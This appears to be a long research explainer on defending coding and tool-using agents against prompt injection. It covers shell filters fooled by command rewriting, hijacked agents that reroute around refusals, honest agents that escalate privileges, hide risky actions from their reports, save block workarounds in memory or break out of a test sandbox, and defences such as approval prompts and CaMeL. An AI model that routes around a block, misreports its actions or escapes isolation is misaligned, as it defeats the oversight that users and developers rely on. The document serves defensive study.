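Coding agents often run commands through a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. Many developers put a filter between the model and the shell to block commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. But the shell rewrites a command before running it, so a filter that checks the original text can allow a command that becomes dangerous after the rewrite. The link filter in EchoLeak had the same defect, because the filter and the chat page used different rules for what counted as a link.

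Adversa AI's *GuardFall* (2026) tested eleven popular open-source agents for this problem and found ten of them exposed. That headline figure combines several situations, and only five of the ten had a filter that the test commands got through:

| Protection against dangerous commands | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that compares the original text with a list | 3 | Nearly all test commands got through, including 16 of 16 on one agent and 22 of 23 on another |
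| Filter that first splits the command into parts, as the shell does | 2 | Fewer got through: 2 of 13 on one agent in its stricter setting, and 4 of 18 on the other |
| No filter, only the user's approval | 3 | No protection once the user turns on automatic approval |
| Isolated environment | 2 | Protected the computer until the user turned the isolation off |
| Filter that interprets the command more fully | 1 | None of 21 test commands ran without permission |

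Longer pattern lists did not solve the problem. One agent had thirty patterns and still failed against all five types of disguise that Adversa AI tried, because it checked every pattern against the same unprocessed text.

A real attack would also require the model to agree to issue the command and the user to have turned on automatic approval or turned off the isolation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the live tests, refused direct requests to run destructive commands but often issued them when they looked like a routine part of a software project. Adversa AI says that automatic approval is common in systems that build and test software unattended. It ran all the attacks in its own lab and did not test commercial agents such as Claude Code, and its report includes no replies from the developers of the agents it tested.

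A developer could instead allow only a short list of safe commands, but this has the same weakness as a list of approved websites. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) points out that a command's options can make it do something quite different from its usual job. Blocking all options would make many commands useless, and blocking only the harmful ones would require the developer to understand hundreds of options across many programs.

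The one agent that passed, Continue, breaks a command into parts as the shell would, checks any commands nested inside it, and asks the user about anything whose effect it cannot predict. Adversa AI still found gaps, such as harmful options on ordinary programs. Continue also asks about many harmless commands, and developers who tire of the questions can turn on automatic approval in its command-line version. With that setting on, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run, although Continue still blocked the six most clearly destructive ones.

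## Does a hijacked agent find another route by itself?

Hijacked agents sometimes find another route by themselves, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how often. In a demonstration against Google's Antigravity and in a 900-run experiment, models pursued the attacker's goal by another path after a refusal, with no new help from the attacker. Several studies of agents that had not been hijacked found that many of them also look for a way around refusals. Developers therefore have to choose whether an agent should carry on after a refusal, ask the user, stop, or continue with fewer tools.

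### Why a refusal may not end the attack

If a computer refuses to let ordinary malicious software open a file, the software can only try the alternatives its author wrote in advance. In an agent, the model reads the refusal as text before choosing its next action. The attacker only has to supply a goal, because the model can work out the steps.

Developers train agents to overcome obstacles, since an agent that gave up whenever a command failed would be of little use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a side effect of this in OpenAI's Codex. Because the agent is optimised to complete the user's task, it is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. If hostile text leads the model to treat the attacker's goal as part of the task, it is under the same pressure to get around approval requirements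 that block that goal.

### The Antigravity demonstration

This happened in the Antigravity attack of November 2025. According to PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, an online guide that the user had asked the agent to follow contained hostile instructions to collect code and credentials for a tool that would supposedly help the user understand the project. Gemini, the model behind Antigravity, treated this as part of its task.

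Gemini's switch from the file-reading tool to the command line worked because Antigravity's protection of the credentials applied to the tool, not to the files themselves. By default, the tool refuses to open files that a project has marked as excluded.

Other default settings made the workaround easier. Antigravity let the model decide which commands needed the user's approval, and its interface encouraged users to leave several agents running in the background. PromptArmor also found three ways to get data out without the browser used in the demonstration. PromptArmor did not report the attack to Google before publishing, because Antigravity already warned new users about data theft. The demonstration shows that a hijacked model can reroute an attack, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

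### What stopped 900 attacks

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Han paired three agent products (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) with each of five Chinese language models. An attacking agent, posing as a remote colleague, tried to get each pair to install a program that would take orders from the attacker. Han ran three versions of the attack 20 times on each of the 15 pairs, recorded all traffic between agent and model, and sorted the runs by what had stopped the attack.

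| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the attack and then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model went through with the attack, but the agent's software blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The agents' software stopped only 82 of the 325 attacks that the model went through with, about a quarter. Han says the figure was low because the models often tried to get the same result another way after a refusal. On Hermes, the model switched from a restricted file tool to the command line. On OpenClaw, it changed a settings file directly after the software refused a command. On Claude Code, it sometimes asked the user for permission. Han had fixed the attacker's procedure in advance, so the attacker was not reacting to the refusals.

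Han reports only that models "often" found another route after being blocked. The 243 successes include both these runs and runs in which the software blocked nothing, so the rerouting rate can't be calculated from the table, though it probably could be from the same recordings.

Some blocks held. On OpenClaw, one version of the attack got the model Kimi-K2.7-Code to comply at least partly in all 20 runs, but the attack never succeeded. The same attack on the same model succeeded every time on Claude Code. Han concludes that blocking works only if it covers every equivalent path.

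Warning the model when untrusted content arrives avoids the need to list those paths. Hermes labels messages from other agents as untrusted, and attacks on Hermes succeeded in 12% of runs, compared with 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code. When Han replaced the label with neutral wording for one attack and model, the success rate rose from 0% to 60% in 20 runs. The label still depends on the model acting on it. Han chose attacks that would produce a range of outcomes, not the strongest available, so the 27% is not an estimate of real-world risk.

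### Honest agents that work around a fault

A hijacked agent pursues an attacker's goal, whereas an honest agent pursues its user's goal but may take steps the user would not allow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a model with goals of its own as separate causes of dangerous actions. The action can look the same in each case, so Anthropic blocks it whatever the cause.

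In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated ordinary faults, with no attacker involved. Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (65%) included behaviour that the researchers rated as medium or high risk. The share was 80% when the agent lacked permission to read a file and 89% when the file was protected, but only 11% when a software component was missing. The 406 successful runs without a fault included one such behaviour. Agents left about half of the risky behaviours out of their reports to the user.

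These totals overstate rerouting because they include failed plans and unsafe advice to the user. By a narrower count, agents running on GPT-5 tried or planned to use administrator rights in 22 of 72 runs with the unreadable file and 44 of 72 with the protected one. The test computers granted those rights without a password, so a stricter set-up would have stopped many of these attempts.

In one run, Claude Code correctly stopped at a network block, but a setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal made it continue. It then found a way around the block and saved how to do so in its memory, where later sessions could find it. Jha, Triedman and colleagues did not test whether a later session would use the method.

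*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a far more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents were being tested without direct internet access. Without any injected instructions, the agents misused a software-download service they were allowed to reach, then exploited several previously unknown flaws and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Agents' persistence varies with the type of block and the model. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a third of coding trials under strict rules met at least one refusal. Trials that hit the network block averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for refusals over administrator rights. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that told agents when it had no answer. Three models then declined to answer 84% of the time, up from 24%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4%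 to 3.2%. The search tool's message wasn't a security rule, but the result suggests that developers should test refusals separately on each model.

### Letting the agent continue

The main argument for telling the agent about a refusal, instead of ending the session, is that many refusals are false alarms or catch honest mistakes. The check in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test, and ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical. *Environment Steering* (2026) adds that explaining the refusal may bring even a diverted agent back to the user's request. Similarly, OpenAI says ChatGPT's link check can block a risky request and tell the agent to try another way.

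Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system on the same principle in *Sapien*. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, then writes rules for which sequences of actions are allowed. If the user asks for a refund to last week's sender, the rules could require the agent to read the list of payments first, and then allow a transfer only if the recipient and amount match a sender and an amount on that list. Software enforces the rules and returns each refusal to the agent with the reason. They argue that asking the user instead would shift enforcement onto the user.

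Honest agents recover from refusals at very different rates. The table compares Codex and Sapien with two other systems that check agents' actions, from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) and *LEANGUARD* (2026).

| System | What happened after refusals |
|---|---|
| Codex, in OpenAI's internal use (Trębacz and colleagues) | The agent found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases |
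| Sapien, long tasks (Tiffany and colleagues) | The agent resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry |
| Sapien, short AgentDojo tasks (Tiffany and colleagues) | A permitted action followed 17 of 54 refusals (31%) |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, airline and retail tasks | The agent still completed 160 of 199 trials that included a refusal (80%) |
| *LEANGUARD* | The agent met the missing requirement for 5.5% of refused actions, or 9.1% when told the reason |

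The rows use different measures, so they don't form a ranking of the systems. The results depend heavily on whether an acceptable alternative exists. In the short AgentDojo tasks, Sapien mostly blocked the one action the task required, so the agent repeated it or gave up. Giving reasons also reduced blocked calls in *LEANGUARD* from 983 to 719. But a refusal can reveal information to a hijacked agent, as *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out.

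These recovery rates don't come from hijacked agents. For hijacked agents, Tiffany and colleagues checked whether Sapien's rules permitted any sequence of actions that would reach the attacker's goal. This check covers every reroute through the agent's tools, including ones a real model might never find. The rules blocked every such sequence for 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on the longer tasks. A plain list of permitted tools did so for 83–87% and 22–35%, respectively. Most of the remaining attacks misused an action that the task needed, for example by putting false content into a file the user had asked for. The analysis doesn't show whether a hijacked agent would return to its proper task after a refusal.

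One live test gives a partial answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the injection test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs also covered Codex on GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, which returns refusals to the agent. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The published figures do not separate attacks that passed the check the first time from those that succeeded after a refusal. No attacks on Claude succeeded with its check on, but this is even weaker evidence about refusals, because attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the check.

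Anthropic and OpenAI both tell the agent to look for a safer approach when an action is blocked, and not to work around the block. A hijacked model may ignore that instruction, so they also limit the number of refusals. Claude Code stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation gives Codex's limits as three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

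The limits matter because repeated attempts make it more likely that one will get past a check, just as repeated messages make it more likely that one will get past a filter. In Anthropic's early tests, the check missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to steal data. At that rate, an agent would have a 16% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts and a 69% chance in 20. The true figures may be lower because a check that has blocked one attempt will probably block similar ones, but this helps less if the model switches to a quite different path.

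### Asking the user

The user knows what they wanted and can approve an unusual action that a general rule would forbid. But Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Testers rejected these commands 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

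A hijacked agent could exploit this fatigue by asking repeatedly. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes such an agent among the attackers a system should withstand. Asking users only after several refusals would produce far fewer requests. Users might then read each request more carefully, but these studies did not test whether they would.

An approval should also cover only one attempt. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an airline agent that tried to make a booking the customer had confirmed, but the attempt failed because of a formatting error. The agent silently tried again, and the software blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The rule inconvenienced an honest agent in this case, but without it an agent could change the booking between attempts and still rely on the old approval.

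### Stopping the task or removing tools

Stopping the task prevents any further attempt in that session, with any tool, but it also means that every false alarm ends a legitimate task. No study here measured the effect of stopping at the first refusal, but Jha, Triedman and colleagues estimated the effect of limiting the number of steps. A three-step limit would have prevented 70% of the runs with risky behaviour and cut short 50% of the successful normal runs. A ten-step limit would have prevented 20% of the risky runs and cut short 11% of the successful normal ones. Stopping at a refusal should interrupt fewer normal runs, because many of them never encounter a refusal.

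Some developers may prefer to block the action and let the agent continue without suggesting an alternative. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that this could make failures escalate, because models rarely have actions refused in training and may respond badly when it happens. It presents this as a hypothesis that none of the studies it covers has tested.

A less drastic response to a suspicious request than stopping the agent is to remove some of its tools. The software could take away the agent's ability to send messages or run commands but still let it finish a summary. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites a test in which agents used forbidden tools 48.5–68.5% of the time when only the prompt restricted them, and 4–37% when the prompt listed the permitted tools. The rate was zero when software hid the forbidden tools, though it hid them from the start, not in response to a refusal.

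The developer still has to know which tools can do the same job. In Antigravity, removing the file-reading tool after the refusal would not have stopped Gemini from reading files, because it could still use the command line. Removing the command line would have prevented that, but a coding agent needs it for much of its normal work.

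## When does a defence create a new weakness?

A defence creates a new weakness if it makes some attack on the system easier than it would be without the defence. Researchers have measured this mainly on chat models, where training against one risk often raised another, and some add-on defences made models accept more unsafe requests. There is less evidence on agents, but examples include a filter that lets an attacker halt the user's task and approval prompts that users learn to click through.

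### How to tell a new weakness from an old gap

If the developer of the mail assistant filters incoming email and an attacker gets in through a calendar invitation instead, the filter didn't create that weakness, because the invitation would have worked just as well before. Approved websites that pass data on to an attacker are usually also gaps that existed before the defence. But if the filter deletes any email thread that looks suspicious, it creates a new weakness, because an attacker can add suspicious text to a thread to make the assistant miss an important message.

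To tell whether a defence created a weakness or left an existing one open, a tester can run the same system with and without the defence and measure risks that the defence was not designed to reduce. If an attack works equally often in both versions, the defence left a gap open. If it works more often with the defence, the defence created or enlarged the weakness. When the defence involves retraining a model, the tester should give the original model a similar amount of harmless training, because any retraining can change how a model behaves.

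### Training against one risk can raise another

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, made this comparison for 32 defended chat models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They produced 18 by applying six defences to each of three models, and took the other 14 from the defences' original developers. The defences targeted harmful answers, social bias or leaks of private data. Across these three areas, they used nine measures, including the share of harmful instructions a model failed to refuse and how often an attack extracted real email addresses from it.

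Meng and colleagues excluded comparisons in which the risk was close to zero, which left 166. The defence significantly raised a risk it did not target in 83 of these and lowered one in 45. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results. The results varied with the defence's purpose. Among the 18 models the researchers produced themselves, defences against bias raised another risk in 22 comparisons and lowered one in 8, while defences against harmful answers raised one in 9 and lowered one in 17.

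Some increases were large. Training Llama-3.2-1B to forget private data raised the share of harmful instructions it failed to refuse from 37% to 50%. Training a Mistral model against harmful answers increased the extraction of email addresses by 60%. Its responses to direct requests for private information did not change, so a tester who only asked directly would have missed the problem. Other significant increases were below 5%. One of the nine measures also counts refusals of harmless requests, so not all 83 increases made a model less secure.

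For four of the increases, the researchers trained the original model on school maths problems for the same number of steps. The risk fell in two cases, and in the other two it rose less than half as much as with the defence. So retraining in general explains at most part of these four increases.

Meng and colleagues suggest that different risks depend on some of the same neurons, the small units inside a model. More activity in one of these neurons can lower one risk and raise another. In five cases where a defence had raised a risk, resetting such neurons to their original activity reversed 21.5% to 94.8% of the increase on a simplified measure. Keeping the neurons' settings fixed during defence training also reduced the side effect, and the defence still met its target. The researchers describe shared neurons as one possible cause of the side effect. Their remedy requires a developer to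 decide in advance which other risk to guard against.

### Lost security, needless refusals and cost

A defence can also "backfire" without making a model less secure. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 jailbreak defences on six open chat models. It measured how often the models accepted unsafe requests and refused harmless ones, how accurate they were, and the computing resources used.

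Only the first of these is a direct measure of security. Zhang and colleagues tested 65 combinations, and in 22 of them the defended model accepted more unsafe requests than the same model with no defence. Most of these increases were small, but seven exceeded five percentage points. The largest came from Self-Paraphrase, which rewords a request before the model answers it. On Llama 3.1, it raised the acceptance rate from 7.5% to 31.5%. Zhang and colleagues say that rewording often preserves the harmful intent. That explains why the defence doesn't help, but not why it made the model accept more unsafe requests. Rewording may also remove the blunt phrases that the model had learned to refuse.

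The unsafe requests were plain questions rather than jailbreaks, so a defence could do badly on this test and still stop the attacks it was designed for. The table shows how differently five of the defences affected one model, Mistral-7B.

| Added defence | Unsafe requests accepted | Everyday requests refused outright | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% |
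| Self-Defend (checks the request's intent first) | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% |
| ICD (adds examples of safe answers to the prompt) | 35.0% | 3.5% | 54% |
| Self-Paraphrase | 31.2% | 2.0% | 32% |
| PPL (rejects statistically unusual text) | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% |
| SmoothLLM (processes altered copies of the request) | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% |

Self-Defend stopped nearly all unsafe requests but made the model almost useless. PPL refused 43% of everyday requests and barely reduced the unsafe ones. Of these five defences, only ICD and Self-Paraphrase made Mistral-7B less secure by this measure. SmoothLLM's main drawback is that it increased delay and energy use by more than 400% on Llama 3.1.

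### More training attacks, weaker agents

Developers often train agents on hostile text from an automated attacker such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a more successful attacker can produce worse training data. The study used two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack two small models across 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282.

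The researchers trained the models on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model copied correct actions. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. The researchers then tested each agent in 40 AgentDojo scenarios against three attacks it had not seen, two of them adaptive. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best. The last column covers PIPETTE-Red, a third tool that He and colleagues built.

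| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings. The widest gap between RL-Hammer and PISmith is 19 hijacked tasks against 11 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The other three gaps are only one or two tasks each, so the finding depends heavily on one setting.

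This compares agents trained on different attacks, so it doesn't show that training was worse than no training. Training probably helped Qwen3-4B, because He and colleagues chose the 40 scenarios from those in which simple attacks had already beaten the untrained model. The effect on Llama-3.1-8B is less clear. The two adaptive attacks beat the untrained model in 7.5% and 17.5% of the scenarios, and both rates are lower than either of Llama's results after reinforcement learning for the older tools. But those results also include a third, fixed attack, and the paper reports that attack's success rate against the untrained model only for a larger set of tasks, where it was 30.5%.

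He and colleagues think repetition in the training data is part of the explanation. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, the model can keep earning rewards by reusing that trick. Both older tools encourage variety only in the text, so RL-Hammer could meet its variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist a few tricks and remain vulnerable to the rest.

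To test this explanation, the researchers sorted the attacks by technique and scored how well each collection's techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE-Red, which earns extra reward for working attacks that use new techniques, reached about 0.60. It also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and produced the most resistant agents in every setting, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. A language model did the scoring, and the researchers did not check its scores against human judgement. They also don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

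Some of the resistance also came with worse performance on ordinary tasks. With no attack present, the Llama agent completed 40% of tasks before supervised training on the older tools' attacks and only 15–16% afterwards.

### What a refusal can reveal

In *Causality Laundering*, Mohammad Hossein Chinaei describes a hijacked agent that tries to read a protected file. The software blocks the attempt, but if it replies "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists. It can then pass this on in an ordinary-looking email. Software that tracks private data would not flag the email, because it contains nothing from the file. By trying many files, the agent could also work out which ones the system protects.

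A refusal that leaks information about a blocked file is usually a remaining gap rather than a new weakness, because without the block the attacker would have got the file itself. A refusal creates a new weakness only if it reveals something the attacker could not otherwise have learned, such as the details of a security rule.

Chinaei proposes software called ARM, which records each refused action and treats the agent's next action as possibly influenced by the refusal. If the agent tries to send an email straight after a refusal, ARM blocks it. In three hand-built scenarios, one of which involved a refusal, ARM stopped every attack and a simpler tracking method stopped none. Chinaei did not test ARM with leading models. He acknowledges that it may block harmless actions, though he did not measure how often, and that it can miss a leak that happens several steps after a refusal. False alarms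 would be a particular problem for honest agents, which often respond to a refusal by trying an acceptable alternative.

A simpler precaution would be to give the same reply whether or not the file exists, but the agent would then have less information to correct an honest mistake.

### Approval fatigue

In a test Anthropic ran, paid testers became less likely to reject dangerous commands as a session went on, which supports OpenAI's concern that frequent warnings train people to click through them. Even inattentive users block a few dangerous actions, so prompts are still safer than letting every action through. Extra prompts create a new weakness when they distract users from the important ones or lead them to turn the prompts off.

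Several studies suggest that this happens:

- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and 80 of those involved automatic approval. Some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.
- In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Only three said they read the prompts carefully.
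- *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured how often people approved actions that went beyond their request. The rate was 40% in a group with human approval, 46% in a group with an automatic mode, and 67% among people who had written their own permission rules. The groups did not see the same selection of actions, so the rules may not have caused the higher rate.

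People also approve requests for reasons other than fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish work rather than growing trust. Software that relaxes its rules after many approvals could therefore treat hurried approvals as real consent.

Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. The website Hyrax reports that, in Anthropic's data, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In simulations with assumed levels of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that showing fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts covered the actions that mattered.

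### From chat models to agents

The side effects that Meng and colleagues found could also occur in agents, because an agent built on a retrained model inherits whatever the training changed. The effects may differ in size, since Meng and colleagues tested small models without tools. A tool-call gate is code outside the model that permits or refuses each proposed action. It doesn't change the model, so it can't cause this kind of side effect, but it can still reveal information through refusals or tire users with prompts.

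The jailbreak results are harder to apply to agents. A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing the request, but an agent facing indirect prompt injection has to ignore the hostile text and still finish the user's task.

He and colleagues tested two models against five fixed attacks, with and without each of seven add-on defences. The attack success rate rose with the defence in only 6 of the 70 combinations, and never by more than about three percentage points. This result is better than Zhang and colleagues' on chat models, but the two tests measured different things, and He and colleagues did not check whether the defences raised unrelated risks.

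PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document or message it flags, creates a different kind of weakness. Against one attack on Qwen3-4B, it cut the attack's success rate from 25% to zero, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 46% to 20%. With no attack, the agent completed slightly more tasks with the filter than without it, so a usefulness test without attacks would have missed the problem. An attacker who only wants to stop the user's work can do so more easily with the filter in place, by planting text that it will flag.

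## Which defences close many routes at once, and what do they leave open?

The defences that close the most routes use software outside the model to check every action an agent proposes. In published tests, several stopped all or nearly all attacks without recognising hostile text. They are less effective against attacks that misuse an action the user's task requires, and the strictest prevent much of an agent's ordinary work. Few researchers have tested them against attackers who adapt.

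### Why one checkpoint can cover many routes

In the mail assistant, a filter on incoming email covers only one of the two ways in. All three ways out begin with a request to run a tool, so a gate on tool calls can block them all. Blocking them closes a complete cut set, regardless of how the hostile text arrived or what it contained.

The gate has to run outside the model, because a hijacked model can ignore a rule in its prompt. It also has to cover every tool that can perform the action it blocks. Antigravity's block on the credentials file did not cover every tool that could read the file.

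The gate's information about who asked for what must also be correct. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an agent that can take part in group chats. Hostile group messages succeeded in all 15 cases on each of five models. OpenClaw passed messages from other group members to the model in the same role as the user's own instructions. A gate that permits whatever the user asked for would mistake those messages for the user's requests if it relied on the role labels.

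Even a well-placed control may cover less than it seems to. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a system of six cooperating agents in 14 ways and tested four defences separately. Signing the messages between agents cut the success rate of attacks through those messages from 31% to 2.8%, but attacks hidden in tool results still succeeded 43% of the time. Limiting each agent to the tools for its role stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool. Attacks in tool results still succeeded 34% of the time, because a hijacked agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use.

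Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together lowered the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their results for the separate types of attack average 3.2%. They used a fixed set of hostile texts and expect adaptive attackers to do better.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents hostile text from reaching the model that decides what to do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

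1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and fetches the email.
3. A separate "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so hostile text in the email can't make it send anything.
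4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email. Anything derived from the address gets the same label. Labels can also record who may see a piece of data.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients and the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

Willison proposed the two separate models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that this separation alone was not enough. Hostile text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the message to the attacker. The labels and the policy check are meant to prevent this.

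In the mail assistant, the program for summarising the day's messages would have no step that opens a link or sends an email. A hostile message could not add such a step, however persuasive its wording, but it could still make the quarantined model write a false summary.

The labels also allow finer control than a sandbox, which restricts what a whole program can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still put confidential data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL can allow email but block a particular message because of where its contents came from.

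Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL offers "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration", but say that it does not fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain its policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before the data is read. This works for a request whose steps are clear from the start, but not for one such as "do whatever the email asks".

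The loss in task completion varies widely between tests. In Debenedetti and colleagues' main configuration, agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. *NOMOS* reports losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) later reran CaMeL as a comparison for their own defence, and they also used AgentDyn, a test with more open-ended tasks.

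| Test | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, CaMeL's main configuration | 84% | 77% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | 79% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini (Wang and colleagues) | 73% | 48% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | 53% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini (Wang and colleagues) | 50% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL in the rerun, but the agent completed no tasks, which left an attacker little to exploit. CaMeL also took about nine times as long per AgentDojo task as an undefended agent.

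CaMeL reduces task completion less when the planning model is better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialist agents. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so an installation that enforces them might complete even fewer tasks.

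### Routes that CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinating agent took job applicants' details from a database agent and passed them to a notification agent. The notification agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so hostile text from the database reached its planning model as a trusted instruction. The notification agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

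Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this gap exists in any hierarchy of such agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data, provided that users can make certain ordinary requests. Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains tool output.

The repair was tested on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the repair. In the test on professional tasks, the repair lowered task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points. The attacks came from the existing benchmark and were not adapted to the repair.

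A hostile page can also influence which part of an approved plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planner can't see the screen, it has to plan for many possibilities in advance, and its plans averaged 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. One branch might dismiss a cookie notice if the page shows one. Foerster and colleagues used a fake notice to make the agent take that branch and click through to another website. In this attack, which they call "branch steering", the attacker can't add an action to the plan but can trigger one that is already there.

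A policy is harder to write for these agents because a click could close a window or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried two more checks, one that compared the screen with the page's underlying code and one that used another model as a double check. They designed attacks against those checks, and each check failed against at least one attack. This is the closest any of these studies comes to an adaptive test of CaMeL, but it tested an adapted version without security policies.

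The adaptation was also much less useful than an unprotected agent. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% when given five attempts at each.

Using only part of CaMeL may bring little benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a gate on shell commands that, like CaMeL, took its permissions from the user's request, but lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. The gate barely changed attack success. The paper claims this only for its own adaptation of CaMeL.

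### Turning a written policy into a gate

*NOMOS*, from October 2026, turns an organisation's existing written rules for staff into a gate on tool calls. A language model reads each sentence of the policy and proposes a rule, using a fixed list of conditions. For instance, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-changing tool for basic economy bookings. Ordinary software then checks the proposed rules and enforces those that pass.

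The checks matter because a gate enforces a faulty rule exactly as written. In one case, a shop's policy required the agent to verify each customer's identity before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was verified, including the two tools that do the verifying, so no conversation could have proceeded. In an experiment without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

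The finished gate makes each decision in microseconds, without calling a language model. It uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so a hijacked agent can't get a payment through by claiming that the user approved it.

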